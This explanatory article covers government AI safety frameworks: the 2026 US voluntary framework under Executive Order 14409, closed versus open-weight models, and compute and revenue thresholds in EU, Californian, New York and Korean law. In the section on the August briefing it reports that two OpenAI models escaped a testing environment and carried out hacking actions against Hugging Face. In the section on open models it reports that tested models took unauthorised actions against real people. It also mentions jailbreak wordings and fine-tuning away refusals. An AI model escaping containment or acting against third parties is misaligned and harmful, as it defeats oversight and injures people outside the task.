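# Government AI safety frameworks and closed frontier models

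## Closed models, open-weight models and what it means for a rule to cover them

Government AI safety frameworks are the laws, orders and agreements through which states test or regulate the most capable AI models. They usually apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models (able to write, program and reason across many fields) that rank among the most capable of their time. Most of the strongest, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed. The developer of a closed model keeps the trained model private, and everyone else uses it through the developer's service or a partner's. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

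Closed frontier models are the main target of these frameworks, and the voluntary framework that the US government finalised in August 2026 reportedly covers nothing else. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on unnamed sources, it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The White House has not published the text. A closed model can still fall outside a framework if it doesn't meet the definition of "frontier", if the event that triggers a review, usually a release, never happens, or if the developer works in another country. The developer can also refuse to take part if the framework imposes no duty.

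### Weights and who holds them

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the model's outputs. After training, a computer uses the weights to calculate an answer to each request. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking anyone. They can also alter the model by training it a little further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

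Developers have several options between keeping the file secret and publishing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) orders them by how much an outsider can do. Nobody outside Google could use its Flamingo model. People can use Midjourney's image generator only through a particular application. Programmers can send requests to Claude 4 from their own software through an API, and OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them the weights. All of these count as closed. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight because the file is available for download. BLOOM, from the research project BigScience, also comes with its code and training data, under a licence that restricts some uses.

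Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also draws the boundary at whether the weights are publicly available. Zhang concedes that a two-way split is crude, since licences, documentation and safeguards vary on both sides of it, but defends it by arguing that developers face a concrete choice about whether to publish the weights.

The US telecommunications agency NTIA pointed out in 2024 that a developer may start from an open base model and customise it into a closed consumer service. Whether that service counts as closed under a rule depends on whether the rule describes the base model or the service built on it.

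Closed models are not by definition more capable than open-weight ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap was smaller on some dangerous skills. Zhang cites OpenAI tests from August 2025 in which the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on questions about troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, names Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron as rare exceptions.

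### What a developer can do after release

Governments care who holds the weights because whoever holds them controls how the model is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for basing access to a model on its capabilities, lists what a developer can do if it hosts a model itself: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that somebody has downloaded.

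| After release, can the developer... | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| see how people use it? | Yes, because requests pass through its own or a partner's servers | No, where copies run on other people's machines |
| cut off a user? | Yes | No. A licence may forbid the use, but the copy keeps working |
| change the safeguards? | Yes, for every user | Only in a new version, which users may ignore |
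| withdraw the model? | Yes | Only from download sites. Existing copies remain |

Suppose people discover a way of wording requests that gets a model to explain how to attack a power station. The developer of a closed model can find the pattern in its logs, close the offending accounts and add a filter that checks all later requests. The developer of an open-weight model can train and publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old version can keep using it.

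Some of the safeguards in an open-weight model come from training, and a user can undo them by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests until it stops refusing. Filters outside the model are even easier to remove, because the user runs the surrounding software and can leave them out. Bengio and colleagues note that many users will lack the skill or motive to do this, and that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual abusers. Neither obstacle does much to stop a determined group that has saved a copy.

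Developers of open-weight models therefore have to do their safety work before release. They can, for instance, remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models as an attacker might, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

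A developer's control over a closed model is incomplete. Users still find wordings that get past the safeguards, and a thief who copied the weights would have everything that someone who downloads an open-weight model has, possibly without any of the precautions taken for an intentional release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model might still be classed as closed because its developer never published it, even though the developer had lost the control that justified the label.

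Releasing a model's weights can still be worthwhile. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records there. Speakers of a language that the big companies neglect can adapt a model to it, and researchers can examine the model directly instead of sending it questions through a company's service. But no one can stop an open-weight model from spreading once it is released, whereas a government that learns of a danger in a closed model after release can ask the developer to change or withdraw it.

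### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

News reports and officials often call any model that people can download "open-source". Software developers use the term more narrowly, for software that normally comes with its source code and a licence that lets people use, change and share it under minimal conditions. Most downloadable AI models don't meet that standard because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code. Bengio and colleagues observe that Meta's Llama models also carry a restrictive licence.

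A permissive licence does not by itself make a model open-source AI. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, reports that it has approved the licences of five of the ten most heavily used models in a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Those five models do not necessarily meet its separate definition of open-source AI.

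The difference between "open-source" and "open-weight" can decide which models are exempt. If a legislature exempts only models that are open-source in the strict sense, many downloadable models remain under the rule, whereas an exemption for every model with public weights would include them all. The reported US definition uses "closed-source", which is similarly ambiguous because a model with public weights and secret training code is literally closed-source. Axios' sources evidently do not read it that way, because they also describe open models as exempt.

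### Four questions to ask of any framework

People say that a rule "covers" a model in two senses. The model may match the description in the rule, or its developer may actually have to do something. Four questions keep these apart:

1. Is the model within the definition? Governments draw the line by the amount of computing that went into training, by the developer's size, by test results or by openness, and a well-known closed model can be on the wrong side of any of them.
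2. Is the developer within the jurisdiction? A state has most power over companies on its own territory, and some over foreign companies that want to sell there.
3. Has the triggering event happened? Finishing training, using the model inside the company, giving it to a first customer and opening it to the public are separate events, and a rule may attach to only one of them.
4. Does anything follow if the developer declines? The consequence may be a fine, a ban on release, the government's displeasure or nothing.

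Heron is an invented closed model, trained by a Seattle company that intends to keep the weights. On March 1, the company plans to give a few banks access as "trusted partners", organisations that receive a model early, and it will open the service to the public some weeks later. This example can be checked against Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. President Trump signed the order in June 2026, and it directed agencies to design the US framework.

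Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Heron could lead the world in mathematics and medicine and still not count if it were poor at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In this example, Heron is very good at this, and when the company asks for a determination, as the order allows, the government decides that the model is covered. If the company had planned to publish Heron's weights, the model would reportedly have been exempt as an open model.

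Jurisdiction is straightforward because the company is in Seattle. The order refers only to "AI developers", but *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes the resulting framework as one for US models. The framework also has little influence over developers elsewhere. One source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and added, "China doesn't care about that." If a company in Hangzhou had made Heron, the model would probably never go through the review, even with identical test scores.

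The order provides for government access for up to 30 days before a release to trusted partners. It applies here because the company plans to give Heron to the banks, and testing could begin on January 30. Officials have reportedly asked companies for models as near to launch-ready as possible (Fortune, 2026). If the company kept Heron for its own programmers, with no plan to release it, the 30 days would never start.

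If the company declines, the order imposes no penalty, and it expressly gives no authority for a mandatory licence or clearance before release. Ramkumar reports that industry executives nevertheless consider it risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns surface afterwards. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and describes the framework as voluntary in name only. These are claims about pressure, which may well be effective, but they don't establish a legal duty. Heron meets the framework's definition, jurisdiction and trigger, and its developer is still not required by the order to submit it. A statute with the same scope and a fine attached would cover Heron in the same way, but would penalise its developer for declining.

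### Kinds of instrument and the bodies that test models

The consequences of a refusal depend largely on the kind of instrument. A legislature can use a statute to impose duties on private companies and punish those that ignore them. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are statutes, and Zhang notes that both require developers to disclose information about their models or how they manage risk. An executive order is a president's instruction to the government's own agencies, and on its own it gives them no powers over companies beyond those in existing law. A voluntary agreement depends on the willingness of its signatories. An export control restricts the transfer of listed technology to foreign countries or foreign persons, and a government can apply one to a model whether or not a safety framework covers it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to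 manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

Specialised government bodies do most of the testing. The best known in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may give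 the testers versions with weakened safeguards or none. This lets the testers measure what a model can do as well as what its safeguards allow.

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its place in the new US framework is unclear, because the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers and Axios reports that officials from various parts of the administration will carry out the reviews. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's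 budget, although most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

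## What the US framework of August 2026 covers

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, and the framework that agencies designed under it determine which models the US government reviews before release. The order is public, but the text of the framework is secret. Officials had to list the framework in an index of withheld records for a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the entry is for a seven-page file titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026.

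The cyber test, the 30-day review period and the early access for trusted partners come from the order, while the restriction to closed models comes from the framework. The public knows of the restriction only through people who heard about the text at or after a White House briefing on August 4.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Most of the order is about defending computer systems against attack, but Section 3 is about the models themselves. In it, the White House gave three departments 60 days, or until August 1, to set up a review system: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department through NIST. The government's best-known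 AI testers work at NIST, so they have only an advisory role in the design.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop and maintain a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers can compare models. The agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not list the tasks or give an example of a capability that would count as advanced.

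The same subsection gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the head of the White House office for cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others. It isn't entirely clear what the NSA director determines. The preceding words are about the threshold, so on a literal reading the director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't name the official who decides whether a particular model meets it. This may matter little in practice, because the director is unlikely to set a classified threshold and then let someone else decide which models meet it.

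Developers may learn only part of this. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold and the benchmark are both classified and that companies want to know early whether the models they are building are likely to fall under the framework. Under Section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. The order does not require developers to ask and sets no deadline for an answer.

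Under Section 3(b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only three. The limit in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow down their releases. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which protect the developer. The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. It does not call for a report at the end of the period, and it gives officials no way to delay the release.

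Under section 3(b)(iii), developers work with the government to select the trusted partners. The stated purposes are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to the people who run the software, provided they can find and repair the flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Under another part of the order, agencies should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

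The government is already using this part of the order. Its index lists 28 records, 27 of them emails, used to tell AI labs which trusted partners were cleared for pre-release access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny reports that the records date from June 25 to September 17, and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. It seems that developers propose their own customers and officials decide which of them get early access. The earliest record predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered before they had finished writing the rules.

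Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a new AI model. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws, such as export controls.

### When the 30 days begin

Many reports count the 30 days back from public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking companies to share previews of powerful models before the public gets them, and EDUCAUSE also refers to public release. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, follows the order's text more closely and counts the 30 days back from when a developer gives other partners access.

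The two versions can put the start of testing weeks apart. Suppose Heron, the invented closed model from Seattle, goes to a few banks on March 1 and opens to the public on April 12. Under the order's wording, government testing can begin 30 days before the banks get the model, on January 30. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch, testing would begin on March 13, when the banks would already have had the model for 12 days.

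The word "other" in "other trusted partners" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The order is written for a staged release, in which the government receives the model first, then a few selected organisations, then everyone else. It has no wording for a developer that skips the middle stage. On a strict reading, such a developer would have no review period at all, which the drafters can hardly have wanted. For that case, "before public release" is probably a fair description of what they intended.

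### What the order leaves undefined

Section 3(a) puts the term "covered frontier model" in quotation marks, like a defined term, but does not define it. Under the order, a model is covered if it passes a threshold set through the classified benchmark. The order does not specify an amount of training compute, a company size or a list of models. Because the agencies must maintain the benchmark as well as develop it, they can presumably revise the threshold as models improve.

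The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models. The words "open", "closed" and "weights" do not occur in it. An open-weight model that met the cyber test would qualify under section 3(a) just as a closed one would, and its developer could give officials access before publishing the weights. The developer could also give trusted partners early access, since until publication it has as much control over the weights as the developer of a closed model.

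The officials who wrote the framework must therefore have decided themselves to limit it to closed models. If so, they can remove that limit without a new order from the president.

### The August 4 briefing

On August 3, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final, but gave no details of its contents. The next day, officials presented it to staff from about 12 AI companies, according to SmarterX. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

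The White House had shown industry a draft before the meeting and received proposed changes, but at the meeting it did not let anyone scan or photograph the final document. Axios reported in September that the companies were essentially relying on memory. Most published details of the definition therefore come from anonymous people recalling a seven-page text they could not take away. Agreement between several of them is reasonable evidence of the main rules, but small differences in wording between news reports mean little.

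To be covered, a model apparently has to meet all three conditions that sources described to Axios: it must be closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk. The framework would therefore exclude open models, whatever their capabilities. Axios' sources said that neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition, and Nolan's source agreed.

It is unclear how these conditions relate to the threshold in the order. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华网) summarises American press reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It says developers should submit closed, proprietary American models that show state-of-the-art cybersecurity and attack capabilities in benchmark tests. If this is accurate, "state of the art" refers to a score on a cyber test, perhaps the one in section 3(a), and the framework's main addition to the order is that the model must be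 closed. If the framework instead means state of the art in general, a model must both pass the cyber threshold and rank among the best overall.

According to Axios, the framework also contains an explicit clause that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once they have been released. This clause is separate from the exemption, which keeps open models out of government testing before release, so officials could test every open model in advance and still keep the clause. The clause is probably meant to reassure the many companies that build products on open models.

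Before release, every model is closed in practice because nobody outside the developer has the weights, so officials applying a closed-only rule must go by whether the developer intends to publish them. The press accounts don't explain how the framework treats a company that sells access first and publishes the weights six months later, or one that takes the exemption and then decides to keep its model closed.

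### Where the accounts differ

The main reports agree that the framework is voluntary and excludes open models. They differ on what kind of risk causes a model to be covered and on whether open models from every country are exempt.

| Account | Risk or capability | Open models left out |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | National security risks | Open models, with no limit by country |
| Dahlkamp and colleagues, for Politico | Cybersecurity risks | Open-source and open-weight models, with no limit by country |
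| Xinhua, from US press reports | Cybersecurity and attack capabilities | US open-weight models |

In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report that three people told them about a plan to vet the cybersecurity risks of top-tier American products. This is narrower than "national security risks", which could also include help with biological or chemical weapons.

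The government is more likely to use the narrower version to select models. The order's threshold rests on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but could not break into a computer would not reach it. In the framework, "national security risk" may mean only what the cyber benchmark detects. But the agencies could have written a broader condition into the framework, since companies are free to agree to more than the order mentions. Officials might then examine a model for other dangers once it had qualified on cyber grounds.

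The second disagreement is over whether the exemption covers only open-weight models made by US companies. Ramkumar's headline in the Wall Street Journal refers to "U.S. Open Models", and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies. Axios and Politico mention no such limit. According to SmarterX, Bloomberg found that Chinese open-weight models also appear to be exempt.

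The difference has almost no effect on the review itself, because a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA in either case. It could matter more for the clause about released models. But even if that clause protects all open models, it limits only how people interpret the framework, and the government could still restrict Chinese models by other means. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" and that officials were still separately negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

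### How the government would handle a model under review

Axios' sources also said that the models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who had access to them. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not specify whose employees.

Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that submitted its best model might have to stop some of its engineers from using it while the government tested it. That would be a considerable demand, and it would affect companies' internal use of unreleased models, which the order does not mention.

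The order's text suggests a more modest possibility. Section 3(b)(ii) makes the government's access subject to insider-risk requirements, which guard against theft and leaks by people with permission to use a system. Limiting the number of government employees who can reach the model would be an obvious way to meet them. The description in the press is too short to confirm this or rule it out.

Officials asked for tests on models that are nearly ready to launch. These tests reveal more about what customers will receive than earlier ones would, because further training and added safeguards can change how a model behaves. They also leave the developer less time, perhaps only days, to fix any problems the testers find before a planned launch. A company can still ask much earlier whether its model will count, since section 3(b)(i) applies to models under development.

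The final text has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to Axios. In one such incident, weeks before the briefing, two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face attributed to them 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

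### Which developers are likely to be in or out

According to Xinhua's summary, sources quoted in the American press expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to go through the review. Dahlkamp and colleagues give OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the developers the policy targets. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. Reuters, as relayed by SmarterX, named Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron among the open-weight systems that the government will not test.

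The boundary between these groups is unclear. Developers of closed models and the White House may interpret "state of the art" differently, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Xinhua. A company whose closed model came fourth or fifth in the usual rankings could not tell from the reported definition whether the government expected to see it.

The definition applies to models, not companies, so a developer can have some models that are covered and others that are exempt. OpenAI's best closed models would presumably be covered, while its open-weight gpt-oss models would be exempt. Meta and Nvidia attended the briefing although the models Reuters named are exempt. A closed model from either company could be covered if it met the other two conditions.

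Nolan reports that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model anyway, or what that would involve. The order alone would let them, because section 3(b) is open to any developer with a covered frontier model. But if the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed one, their open-weight models would not qualify.

### Plans to bring in open models

The exemption for open-weight models looked provisional from the start. On August 4, officials told industry members that they were considering extending the framework to these models, the Daily Signal reported the next day. Two of its sources said that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others said this was because officials meant to change the framework as the technology developed.

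A week later, WIRED reported a firmer plan, under which open models could come into the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The payments news site PYMNTS summarized the plan in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) and noted that it would reverse, or at least soften, what officials had told companies earlier in the month. *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a fuller summary from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports that people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials would almost certainly revise the framework, and that a White House official expected it to include open models within the coming months.

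The same official said open models would go through pre-release testing once they matched the "frontier" capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested models from both families in July, with internet access and with key cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

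Naming particular models would make a large difference to open developers. The "state of the art" advances as the leading models improve, so an open model that always stayed a few months behind the best closed ones might never meet it. The capabilities of Mythos and GPT-5.6 are a fixed threshold, which open models will pass if they keep improving. If the gap of less than a year that Bengio and colleagues estimated holds, open models should reach that threshold by about the middle of 2027. Officials would then have to either test open models that were well behind the leading ones or raise the threshold.

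According to ifeng, officials had concerns about both excluding open models from the framework and including them. If only closed models could get something like official approval, businesses might avoid open models even where they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to build them. But testing open models for up to 30 days could hold back their development. Other parts of the government were pressing the White House to make more complete arrangements with the leading labs because they found the framework too vague.

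The government does not appear to have announced any extension of the framework by early December 2026, though it may have revised the text quietly. Its index of October 30 lists only the July 31 version. However, Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that brought the lawsuit, had requested the text that an official said was complete by August 1, so the search might have missed a later revision. Officials were still refusing to produce key documents in early November, when The Information published *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The version that companies saw on August 4, which covers only closed models, is the latest whose contents anyone has publicly described.

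## Defining the frontier by training compute and company size

The US threshold is classified, but the European Union, California, New York and South Korea publish theirs. These published thresholds are based on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The count is the same whether the developer later publishes the model's weights or keeps them private.

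The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. The developer has to reserve the chips for a large training run well in advance, so it knows roughly how much arithmetic the run will involve. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the recitals of the EU's AI Act rely on this point. Compute also combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data in one figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but the most suitable one at present.

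### How to count the operations

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

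The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token, so P should be the number of active parameters. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, which is below the EU's main threshold of 10^25, and 6.0 × 10^25 with all of them, which is above it.

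Suppose that the invented model Heron has 400 billion active parameters, and that its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Heron's initial training uses seven times the EU's compute threshold but less than California's, which is 10^26. The company then trains Heron further to follow instructions and write better software. This adds 40% to the compute used, bringing the total to about 1.01 × 10^26, just above California's threshold. Whether Heron crosses that threshold therefore depends on whether the later training counts.

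In the Commission's second method, a developer calculates C by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For Nvidia's H100, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes the chips achieve half of that. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would finish Heron's first stage of training in about 84 days.

Developers may estimate training compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. For Heron's total, that allows a true figure from about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^26. California's definition has no such margin, and Heron exceeds its threshold by less than 1%.

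### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU has two training-compute thresholds. The Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The higher threshold applies to both open and closed models, although some open-source models below it are exempt from certain paperwork.

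The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to make their estimate before the main training run starts, so Heron's developer would have to report a model that did not yet exist. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to that run. They also want a clearer account of how certain a developer must be that it will pass the threshold.

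A developer can contest the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that its model will not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

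These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Some in industry proposed 10^26. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but as of April the Commission had not committed to a change. In July the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes as an effort to simplify the Act. The amendments probably did not change the threshold,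 since the Commission can do so without new legislation and had preferred to keep the issue separate from such reforms.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same number but is not yet in force. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, an amended version that closely tracks California's law. Under the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

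South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details have applied since January 22, 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The safety duties apply from 10^26 training operations, but *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the law firm ZwillGen, explains that a model must also meet other criteria, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology. A model trained with 10^26 operations could therefore drop out of the Korean rules as newer models overtake it, while in California it would stay a frontier model indefinitely.

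| Law | Training compute | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Generates language, or images or video from text | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Developer may contest; Commission may add models | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
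| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology, among other criteria | In force |

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the government on models above that level, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A short-lived US export rule issued that month also used the figure, and Korean officials had it in mind when they chose their own threshold.

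### Which training counts

In California and New York, the count includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Heron's extra 40% therefore counts, and Heron is a frontier model in California.

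Developers often train a model on synthetic data written by another model. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this data unless the data is public, and it includes the samples the developer rejects. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The American definitions don't mention data generation, so a developer could report different totals for the same model in the EU and California.

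The Commission doesn't count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments or separate models that only score the main model's answers during training. But it treats everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model, so giving an updated model a new name doesn't restart the count.

A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of Heron's first-stage total is 2.4 × 10^25. If the model is one with systemic risk and the company can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is about seven times lower than the threshold based on Heron's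 total. This lower threshold will often apply to companies that fine-tune a closed model, because its developer has not disclosed the training compute.

California's definition of a developer leads to a similar result for small modifications. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A start-up that downloads a very large open-weight model and briefly fine-tunes it would not qualify.

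### Company-size tests

Some laws combine a compute threshold for models with a second test for companies. SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), combining the two tests is a way to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies.

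If Heron's developer had revenues of $300 million last year, it is a frontier developer under California law but not a large one. When it releases Heron, it must publish a basic report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments or report to the state on the dangers of using Heron internally. It also can't be fined under SB 53, whose civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. New York's act also limits its penalties to large frontier developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

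Revenue is easier to check than compute, especially for publicly traded companies, and including affiliates' revenue stops a large corporation from avoiding the threshold by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. But revenue measures past sales, so a start-up with $5 billion from investors and few customers could train a model larger than Heron and still face only the lighter requirements. California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

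Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition to the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

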